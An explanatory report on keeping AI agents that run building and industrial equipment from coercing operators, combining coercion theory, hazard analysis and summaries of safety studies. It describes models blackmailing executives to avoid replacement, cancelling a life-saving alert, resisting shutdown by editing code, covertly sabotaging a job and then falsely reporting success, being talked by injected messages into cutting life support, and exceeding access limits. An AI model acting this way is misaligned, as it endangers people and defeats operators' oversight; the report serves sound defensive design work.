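# Keeping AI agents that control physical equipment from coercing their operators

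## How an agent with physical control could coerce people

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Most agents act on files, websites and databases, but a growing number also act on equipment such as heating plant, door locks, pumps, robots and production lines. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control such equipment operational technology (OT), and they have long experience of keeping its failures from injuring people. Agents add a new difficulty because they can also write to the people who depend on the equipment, and so can make heat or an unlocked door conditional on meeting a demand. These people include operators, who are responsible for the equipment, and occupants, who are only inside or near it.

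### Where agents control equipment now

In October 2026 Honeywell Technologies launched Forge Cognition, a platform that places agents on top of the systems that heat, cool, secure and power a building. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the platform has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, and that Honeywell has not switched on the autonomous one. The company tried the platform on about 900 pieces of equipment at Nvidia's headquarters. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which each customer will decide. He said he would not deploy the agents without his own control system in place.

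That restraint is a product setting, and other vendors choose their own settings. Willow has released what it calls "supervised, autonomous action" for buildings, and Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) reports that Fortune 100 companies use Willow in their building portfolios. The article appears to rely on the vendor's own count, and it doesn't specify how much the agents do before a person approves.

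In factories, agents mostly write control programs. Siemens announced on 25 November 2026 that it was extending its engineering agent to the control system that chemical, pharmaceutical and oil and gas plants use. The agent there explains and checks existing control logic and builds new modules. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, describes an assistant that writes code for a small sorting plant, where compressed-air cylinders push metal discs off a conveyor belt. An engineer has to confirm before the code goes onto the plant's controller.

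### From a command to a moving valve

Suppose an agent has to keep the third floor of a building at 20 °C. It reads a temperature of 18 °C and calls a tool to open a hot-water valve to 40%. The tool is a small program that sends a request to the supervisory software, which in a building is called the building management system. This software checks that the agent's account is allowed to write to that valve, then sends the number 40 over the network to a controller, the computer that drives equipment directly. In industry, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller repeatedly runs a short program that reads the inputs, does a calculation and sets the outputs. On its next pass, it puts 4 volts on a wire where 10 volts would mean fully open, and a motor turns the valve. The valve and its motor form an actuator, a device that acts on the physical world. As the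 room warms, a sensor's signal changes, the controller converts the signal into a temperature, and the supervisory software stores that temperature for the agent to read.

Engineers commonly sort these devices into the levels of the Purdue model, which divides an industrial network into layers. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use the model in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology to show where AI is already used.

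| Purdue level | What sits there | In the heating example | Uses of AI in the agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, valve motor | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | Controller for the valve | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Heating screens of the building management system | Early signs of equipment trouble |
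| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, stored data | Records for all floors | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Energy accounts, work orders | Agents and language models for business processes |

The agencies say language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the equipment below. But an agent on a level 4 server can move a valve at level 0 if every layer in between passes its commands down, and the new building products are designed to make that connection.

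The level of the control system that an agent can write to matters as much as where the agent runs. If the agent can only send a target temperature, any limits an engineer put in the controller's program still apply, but an agent that can load a new program onto the controller can remove them. Kersting and Benndorf separate the two kinds of access with four steps (advice, code, compilation, deployment), and the engineer starts each step that has an effect outside the chat.

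The information that operators get back from the equipment deserves the same attention. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that 90% to 95% of alarms in the security and access system at Nvidia's headquarters were false, and Honeywell trained a model to separate the real alarms from the false ones. Operators there can open each alarm and check the model's classification. Without such a check, or a plain thermometer on the wall, an operator knows only what the agent reports about the building.

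### What counts as coercion

Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" still frames the philosophical debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his account, in which P coerces Q when P aims to keep Q from doing something, P credibly tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it the worse choice, and Q holds back partly to avoid that consequence. For example, an agent that controls a care home's heating might try to keep the night manager from ending its session by warning that the heating will stay off if the manager does. If the manager leaves the session running because of the cold, the agent has coerced the manager under this definition.

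A proposal such as "do this and you will have heat" could be a threat or an offer, and telling which requires a baseline. Nozick used the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat leaves people worse off than that course if they refuse, and an offer does not. But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what people have a right to. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip one beating in return for a service. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, yet almost everyone would call it a threat. Similarly, if an agent has kept a floor of a building cold for a month, restoring the heat starts to look like a favour. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer therefore used what the recipient ought to have as the baseline, and also required that the threat leave no reasonable choice but to give in.

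In practice, an installation's operators should write down the baseline of what occupants are entitled to before the agent arrives. It includes heat, water, light and a way out, regardless of what the agent has recently provided. By the same test, many ordinary refusals are not coercive. Few people think a utility coerces a customer by cutting off power over an unpaid bill, and a circuit that prevents a saw from starting while its guard is open does not coerce anyone either.

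Coercion differs from direct force. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished taking what one wants from making someone give it. Coercion works through harm that the victim expects and can still avoid, so the victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that giving it will bring relief. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) bases the distinction on whether the target still has a decision to make, which brute force prevents. The same action by an agent can be force, coercion or an accident. An agent that locks a door to keep a technician out of the server room is using force. If it locks the door and demands a password before it will open it, that is coercion. If it locks the door because it misread a fire drill, that is an accident.

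Biddle also uses Schelling's distinction between deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an action such as switching the agent off, and compellence, a threat meant to produce an action such as handing over the password. Compellence is hard even for powerful states. Biddle cites a review of five studies by Alexander Downes, who concluded that it succeeds only about 35% of the time. Those studies concern governments, so the figure is weak evidence of how one manager in a cold building would respond to an agent's threat.

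Under Nozick's definition, a threat is not coercion if the target refuses to comply. A safety assessment has to count failed threats too, because the agent may still carry them out, for example by turning off the heating.

### When a threat works

A person under threat compares two losses. Complying costs some amount c. Refusing costs nothing if the threat is empty and L if the harm follows, where L is the loss that this person cannot avert alone. Write p for the chance, as the person sees it, that the harm will follow. The expected loss from refusing is then p × L, and the person has reason to yield when

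c < p × L.

Daniel Ellsberg, the strategic analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, used this comparison in lectures on blackmail in 1959. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* illustrates it with a loss of 0 for resisting successfully, 20 for complying, and 100 for resisting and being punished. If p is the probability that resisting leads to punishment, the two choices have equal expected losses when p × 100 = 20, or p = 1/5. Above this critical probability, the victim should comply. Casselman concedes that nobody can measure these quantities so precisely in real life, but the formula still shows which quantity a designer can change.

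In the care home example, on a January night, the message demands that the manager approve a remote account that the home's rules forbid. Approving it would cost about $20,000 in later investigation and repair. If the heating stays off until a technician arrives in the morning, the home must move residents and will probably have burst pipes, for a loss of $100,000. The manager puts the chance that the threat is real at 0.3. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $30,000, compared with $20,000 for complying, so the manager approves the account.

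Now suppose the builders had fitted the boiler with its own thermostat and a hand-operated valve, on wiring the agent cannot reach. The manager can restore the heat within half an hour, and L falls to 10. At p = 0.3, the expected loss from refusing is 3. Even if the manager is certain the agent will carry out the threat, the loss is 10, still less than the loss of 20 from complying. Because p cannot exceed 1, a threat with L below c gives the manager no reason to yield, however credible it is and whatever the reason for it.

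The threatener has some influence over p, the probability the operator assigns to the threat being carried out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists ways to make a threat believable, including binding oneself irrevocably and appearing irrational. Software could do both easily. An agent could bind itself by scheduling a command to run at midnight unless someone cancels it, and operators would not be surprised by erratic messages from a language model. The designer chooses the valves, wiring and spare heaters, which affect L, the operator's loss if the threat is carried out.

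Threatening the agent in return is a weaker remedy. Schelling observed that one side's power to hurt back typically does not reduce the other side's power to hurt. A promise to delete the agent tomorrow may lower p, if the prospect affects the agent's behaviour at all, but it does not restore the heating tonight. Doubt that compliance will prevent the harm helps the victim more. If q is the chance that the harm comes even after compliance, the condition becomes c < (p − q) × L, so a manager who expects the heating to fail either way has no reason to comply. A smaller L still leaves the agent less to bargain with.

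Separation does not stop small demands. With L at 10 and p at 0.3, a demand still succeeds if giving in means a loss of only 2 for the manager, because 2 is less than 3, the product of L and p. Small concessions can add up to a large one, so the fallback has to bring L below the loss from the smallest concession worth preventing. It has to do this for the person with the most to lose, since half an hour without heat may only inconvenience the manager but endanger a frail resident.

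### Three sources, one wire

A harmful command can start with a mistake. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), staff programmed a four-legged robot with help from the company's model, Claude. They told it to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that another team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot and powered it off before it hit anything. People made this error, but an agent can also give a valid command that is unsafe in the robot's surroundings. Kersting and Benndorf had to tell their model where the parts of the sorting plant were, because the list of signals and labels did not include this information.

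An outsider can also hijack the agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in something the agent reads, such as a maintenance ticket, so that the model treats it as an instruction. Finally, the agent may issue the command in pursuit of its own goal, for instance to avoid a shutdown that would leave its task unfinished. How readily current models do this has to be tested by experiment. CISA and ASD's ACSC list prompt injection and fabricated answers in their table of risks, but not an agent pursuing its own goal.

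The valve's controller receives the number 0 and the voltage on the wire drops to zero whether the agent misread a sensor, followed a planted instruction or was backing up a threat. A device that acts only on the water temperature will therefore respond the same way in all three cases, and its designer doesn't need to work out the agent's likely goals first.

This holds only if the agent cannot access the device. A barrier that is good enough against mistakes may fail against a hijacker, who will look for a way round it, or against an agent pursuing a goal, which might do the same. Either could try a second route to the valve, switch off an alarm beforehand, or wait for the coldest night.

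Functional safety engineers have terms for such barriers. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a boiler that can overheat. A safety function automatically brings the equipment to a safe state, in which it does no harm, when a sensor detects a dangerous condition. Standards grade safety functions by how rarely they fail when needed. On the boiler, a temperature switch cuts the current to the fuel valve and a spring pushes the valve shut. The shut valve is the safe state, and the boiler reaches it even in a power cut. An interlock prevents an action unless a required condition holds. For example, the burner cannot light unless water is flowing. An interlock is independent of the agent if the two share no sensor, logic, actuator or access path. The agencies likewise advise in their guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational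 technology.

The older vocabulary fits an agent that overheats the building better than one that withholds heat. Shutting off the fuel keeps the boiler from bursting, but it also leaves the residents upstairs without heat in January, which is what the message threatened. An interlock can stop an agent from overheating the building, but if the agent withholds heat, the residents need someone who can turn it on without the agent.

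## How much hostile behaviour to plan for

An owner who pays for a spare heater or a hand-operated valve will want to know how likely the agent is to make it necessary. The evidence comes from simulations, some trials with robots and a few incidents on the open internet. Measured rates of harmful behaviour range from 0% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, the wording of its instructions and the source of the messages it reads.

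### The blackmail tests of 2025

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an agent that read all the email of a fictional company and could send messages without anyone's approval. Its standing instructions from the deployer, called the system prompt, were to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was turning away from that goal, and that an executive who was having an affair would replace the agent later that day with a model that had opposite aims. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted the runs in which the agent used the affair to try to stop the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, though a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

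In a more extreme version, which is closer to building control, Kyle is trapped in a server room where the temperature and oxygen level will kill him. The agent can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services, a power meant for drills and false alarms. Anthropic reported results for ten models, after excluding any that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when they had no conflict with Kyle. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. The agent could let Kyle die by cancelling the alert, without operating a valve or a motor.

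Anthropic calls the alert scenario "extremely contrived", and the blackmail scenario is contrived too. Anthropic's staff repeatedly rewrote the prompts to raise the rate of harmful behaviour in two Claude models. They closed off the honest alternatives, for example by hinting that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. They also placed the affair and the replacement close together in the text, which may have nudged models to use everything they had read.

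The control runs show that this objection applies only in part. When Anthropic removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. When it kept the replacement but described the new model as having the same goals, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs and GPT-4.1 in none. The tests therefore measured what models did under these pressures, not how often a working agent will face them. Replacing software is routine maintenance, though, and an agent that reads a building's work orders may well learn that it is about to be replaced.

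A model might also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Anthropic doubts anyone can be sure that these statements reflect what drives the model's behaviour, but if they do, tests of this kind understate the danger.

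Instructions against harmful behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when it was told not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage. An instruction not to disclose confidential information to outsiders cut its rate of leaking documents from 96% to 75%. The system prompt of any agent that runs equipment should include such instructions, but residents' safety can't depend on them, because they failed more than a third of the time under pressure.

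### What better training changed

These models are all old now, and developers have trained their successors differently. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures at Anthropic mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered agents with tools. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like the tests, but this lowered the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons brought the rate down to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

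Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports Anthropic's claim that newer models no longer blackmail at all. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A score of zero on a published test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A buyer would need to know whether the vendor trained the model on similar scenarios and how it behaves in very different ones, which probably include a boiler room in January.

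In July 2026, some of the same researchers looked for new failures and found them (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). They placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory where the agent had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it, restricted its right to post messages and queued the job for 10 p.m. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without authorization in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

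One of the hidden interventions would be easy to adapt to a building. Gemini planted a file of zeros where the job would load its data, so the job ran for three hours, produced normal logs and changed nothing that mattered. Gemini then reported that the run had succeeded, and disclosed the substitution only when the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data. An agent controlling a building's heating could similarly report that a valve was open and the schedule complete while the radiators stayed cold.

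The other 11 models intervened covertly in one of 220 runs. Open interference was far more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the job in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 7, and both told the team each time. In another scenario, an agent running GPT-5.5 found evidence that its user was defrauding investors, and it warned the investors after the user had told it to stop acting. Many people would approve of that warning, but for an operator of equipment, an agent that puts a job on hold over a sincere objection is already withholding a service, whatever its reasons.

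Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures because they developed the laboratory scenario largely by testing it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different scenario might draw worse behaviour from models that did well in this one. Whether a model suspected a test also explains little about its behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation, and it covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

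Another objection is that test prompts push models too hard. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, and that companies rarely write prompts that do stress it. Leaving "at all costs" out of a system prompt is easy and worth doing, but it may not be enough. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that their prompts had no such language, yet in their experiments Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model it had a good working history with.

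### Resisting shutdown, or misreading the instructions

The sharpest dispute over what the experiments show concerns shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

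Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers conflicting instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The user had told the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, without saying which took priority. The researchers built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem. With no warning about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of runs. When the user's message warned of a shutdown and told the model to allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the message also put shutdown above the maths problems and explained how to comply, compliance reached 100% over 1,000 runs. It remained at 100% when the message added that a newer model would replace this one after a wipe. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over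 500 runs each.

An independent replication found the same pattern. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, a participant used Palisade's published code to test o4-mini, running it 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted in about 15% of runs with Palisade's wording and in none with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind concludes that this environment reveals a risk of accidents more than a model with its own agenda. A commenter on the post argued that the two are hard to separate, because a model that notices a shutdown would block its task and acts to prevent it is already following the logic that people worry about. The commenter added that a clearer prompt removes only one instance of that logic. One reply held that a model can protect a particular task without any general tendency to protect itself. Thorstad sides more with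 the sceptics, pointing out that there was only one task, that it was harmless, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

The sceptics seem right that these runs are poor evidence of a survival drive. Whether the agent has one matters little for a building, because the pump keeps running either way. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and people can only write instructions for conflicts they foresee. An agent ordered to keep residents warm and to stop when told will face a conflict the first time a technician wants it off on a cold night. Its instructions should state which order takes priority, and the means of stopping it should work even if the instructions don't.

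*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* later extended Palisade Research's test to a robot dog, which a language model steered around a room on patrol using the dog's camera. A red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" would switch the robot off at its next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, for instance by editing the relevant code. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour but did not end it in simulation.

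With only ten trials, a result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60% (95% interval). The ambiguity objection also applies, because the robot had a patrol to finish. The button's design is more instructive than the percentage. Pressing it triggered a shutdown that depended on code the model could edit, whereas a switch that disconnected the battery would not have relied on such code.

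### Talking an agent into harm

Outsiders can also give an agent a motive for hostile behaviour. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes tests in which researchers used only text to manipulate robots that ran on language models. The robots refused blunt orders such as "hit that person" but complied with hazardous requests presented as dialogue for a film script. One commercial robot dog identified crowds as the best places for an explosive. The researchers could address the robots directly, but someone attacking a building's agent may have to rely on prompt injection.

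Habdank's *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* tested that situation in October 2026. No other experiment comes as close to an agent that controls a building. Habdank put agents in charge of a simulated lunar habitat, based on NASA's BioSim software, with orders to keep a crew of four alive. Each agent worked up to 24 four-hour shifts. In each shift it read the state of the air and the equipment, changed settings if necessary, and read a communications link. For the first six shifts, the link carried only true measurements. From the seventh shift, a message from the attacker followed the measurements.

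The attacker could only use messages to persuade the agent, and could not falsify a sensor or switch anything off. The persuasion was indirect. In one script, the attacker described the habitat as a rehearsal in which a good agent would show that it had noticed it was a rehearsal. In another, the attacker said that a different console was responsible for keeping the crew alive. The four main scripts did not name any equipment until the tenth message. An agent that switched off the oxygen supply or carbon dioxide removal still saw accurate readings of the air and the crew, and it could switch the equipment back on in any later shift.

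Habdank ran 893 episodes with 11 models and kept 720 from ten models after technical checks. In 35 of them, the whole crew died while the agent kept life support off. No agent cut life support in the 38 full-length episodes without an attack. The scripts were the same across channels, but the system prompt described the channel as the agent's own commission ("trusted"), as messages from a peer, or as unverified text that carried no orders ("untrusted"), or left it unlabelled.

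| Model | Channel | Episodes | Cut life support | Still off at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | Trusted | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Grok 4.6 | Untrusted | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Trusted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Peer | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, original prompt | Trusted | 16 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6, three variants, extended prompt | Trusted | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
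| GPT-6, three variants | Trusted | 33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Trusted, peer and untrusted | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best news in the study is that GPT-6 cut life support in only 1 of 33 episodes, and restored it in the next shift, whereas GPT-5.6 cut it in 16 of 17. The two Grok 4.7 rows are at least as important to a designer. Grok 4.7 received the same words in both conditions and obeyed them every time on the trusted channel but never on the peer channel, so choosing which messages count as instructions to the agent is a safety decision.

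Most of the agents that cut life support worked out that step themselves. In 70 of the 90 episodes in which this attack led to a shutdown, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment, so software that searched incoming text for dangerous requests would have found none. In 45 of the 90 episodes, the agents restored life support at least once, and in 26 of those they later cut it again. An operator who sees the heating return after an attack therefore can't assume that the trouble is over.

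Habdank also ran a parallel attack that asked agents only to skip a redundant check of the communications link, to test whether the danger to life made them harder to persuade. No model refused the lethal request significantly more often than the harmless one. On the trusted channel, GPT-5.6 complied with the lethal request more often, leaving life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes and skipping the check in 5 of 17. The comparison is imperfect because an agent could look up in its instructions whether the check was still required but could not test whether the habitat was a rehearsal. Still, the result gives designers reason to doubt that an agent will refuse a command simply because someone might die.

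The samples are small. Habdank notes that no shutdowns in six episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. By the same method, Claude Sonnet 5's true rate could be up to about 23%, given no shutdowns in 13 episodes, and GPT-6's could be up to about 15%, given its single shutdown. Habdank also developed the attacks mainly against Grok, which may make Grok look worse than the other models, and gave different scripts to different model families. GPT-6 faced only a script that had worked on its predecessor, and never the scripts that had most often led GPT-5.6 to leave life support off. An attacker who wrote a script specifically for GPT-6 might succeed more often.

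Here, too, the models may have known that the crew was not real. In 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7 used words such as "simulation" in its recorded reasoning before the attack began. It did so in five of the six trusted-channel episodes and five of the six peer-channel episodes. But all six trusted-channel episodes ended with life support off, while it never cut anything in the peer-channel episodes, so recognising the test can't account for the difference. GPT-5.6 returned no record of its reasoning, so nobody can say whether GPT-6 did better because it was quicker to spot a test.

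Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of only two production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests, according to Kutasov and colleagues. In half of its lunar episodes in this study, it cut life support. A configuration error makes its results hard to compare across channels, though Habdank considers the shutdowns themselves valid evidence. Training against blackmail evidently did not prevent hijacking, which is a different failure.

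### Incidents outside the tests

An AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. Willison (2026) drew attention to the incident on 12 February 2026. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, describes the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. Lynch and colleagues also read it as coercion, and in Schelling's terms it would be compellence.

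It is uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. A reader commenting on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The case is therefore weak evidence about what models do when left alone, but better evidence that people will release agents carelessly and that an agent that controls no equipment can still pressure a named person if it can publish.

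Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less personal cases from the company's own testing. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world effects minimal. The link-shortening case is trivial in itself, but the agent got past a limit on its tools, and engineers will want to limit the tools of agents in buildings too.

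In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms in general. The case supports the view that unclear instructions cause much of the trouble, and it shows that a list of forbidden actions gives little protection when its author forgets one. The police marked the tip as spam and said it was unacceptable that detecting and reporting the incident took two months.

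More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so these runs don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

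Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A model can go further than it otherwise would because it mistakes a real system for an exercise. An agent that controls a care home's heating could do the same if it took the home for a simulation. This adds to the usual worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

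Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests such events are rare, but dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no route to an outside system. Since then, the company has not relied on training alone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, separate from the agent, that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

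### What to assume in a design

A designer can reasonably assume that a good current model, with clear instructions and no hostile text in its input, will rarely act against the people it serves. The control runs and the lunar episodes without an attack support this assumption, but it holds only for the model version, prompt and channels tested. GPT-6 was much safer than GPT-5.6 against the same attack, while Grok 4.7 obeyed the trusted channel as reliably as Grok 4.6 had. If the vendor changes the model, or an installer lets the agent take orders from a maintenance inbox, the old results no longer apply.

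Planners also have to multiply a low rate by the number of occasions for resistance. Suppose a company runs the same agent in 500 buildings and replaces it with a new version every month, which makes 6,000 replacements a year. If the agent resists one replacement in 1,000, the company should expect six incidents a year. Tests of 13 or 33 episodes are far too small to measure a rate that low. Many incidents could also happen at once, because all 500 agents share the same weaknesses and one planted message in a shared weather feed could reach them all on the same night.

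Choosing a more robust model and writing clearer instructions are worth doing because they will make hostile behaviour rarer. But neither gives a figure that could take the place of a working valve in a safety calculation. Engineers should design the equipment around the agent on the assumption that the agent will at some point send the most harmful command its access allows, or refuse to send the one that people need.

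## Listing what the agent could threaten or withhold

To design against the agent's most harmful command, engineers need to know which command that is, so the first design task is a list. A small team goes through every actuator the agent can reach, directly or through other software, and answers five questions about each:

1. What harm can the agent do with it?
2. What do people lose if the agent refuses to use it?
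3. How soon does the harm follow?
4. Who is exposed, including people who have never dealt with the agent?
5. What can those people do without the agent?

The team then asks the same questions about actuators used together, such as a lock and a heater, and about the information the agent holds. It uses the fifth answer to turn the list of hazards into a list of leverage, which is the harm the agent could do or the service it could withhold, excluding anything people can prevent or replace without the agent. In the care home, the hand-operated valve removed most of the agent's leverage.

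### A laboratory building

Suppose a company has a three-storey laboratory building where about 60 people work by day and one or two at night. In the first draft of the design, an agent runs the fans that draw solvent vapour out of the fume cupboards (ventilated cabinets where chemists handle dangerous substances) and the supply fans that replace the air. It also runs the boiler and the door locks. In the server room, it controls the cooling and can trigger or hold back the fire suppression system, which floods the room with nitrogen and argon until the oxygen falls from 21% to about 12%. Most fires go out at that level, and a healthy adult can usually bear it for about five minutes, long enough to leave.

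The server room measures 10 by 10 by 3 metres and holds twelve cabinets that give off 5 kW each. Its only door has an electric lock that stays locked in a power cut to keep thieves out, and the exit button inside works only through the building management system. The laboratory doors have ordinary handles inside, and their locks open when the power fails. The agent also reads the camera feeds, the door log and staff email, passes on alarms and writes to staff. A careful engineer would object to several of these choices, and listing what the agent could threaten or withhold helps show which objections matter most.

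### HAZOP and STPA

Chemical engineers have made such lists since 1963, when three people from Imperial Chemical Industries met over several months to review the design of a phenol plant (Miller and Lakhani, *PHAs*, 2025). Their method became the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, and the International Electrotechnical Commission now publishes a guide to it, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A HAZOP team divides a plant into sections and applies guide words to each quantity in a section, such as flow or temperature. Risky Thinking's *Guide Words* lists eleven, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late". For each resulting deviation, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and recommends more safeguards where these seem too weak.

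In the laboratory, "no flow" in the fume-cupboard duct leaves vapour in the room, and "reverse flow" blows it at the chemist. With "more flow", the agent could make the door hard to open without touching the lock. If it ran the extract fans at full speed and turned the supply fans off, the pressure in a tightly sealed laboratory might fall 200 pascals below that in the corridor. This would put a force of 400 newtons on a door of two square metres. Someone pushing the door outwards at the handle would need about half that force, roughly the weight of 20 kg.

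System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines commands instead of pipes. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for unsafe commands, and work out how each could come about. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Context matters because braking an aircraft is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. The handbook distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, which the table applies to two of the laboratory's commands.

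| Kind of unsafe control action | Unlock the server room | Run the fume-cupboard fans |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Door stays locked during a gas release | Fans stay off while chemists use solvents |
| Given when it causes harm | Door opens for a thief | Full extraction with no supply air holds the door shut |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Door opens ten minutes after the gas release | Fans start after vapour has spread |
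| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Door locks again before the second person is out | Fans stop while a reaction still gives off vapour |

The first row covers withholding, so STPA suits the problem of coercion better than its origins in accident prevention might suggest.

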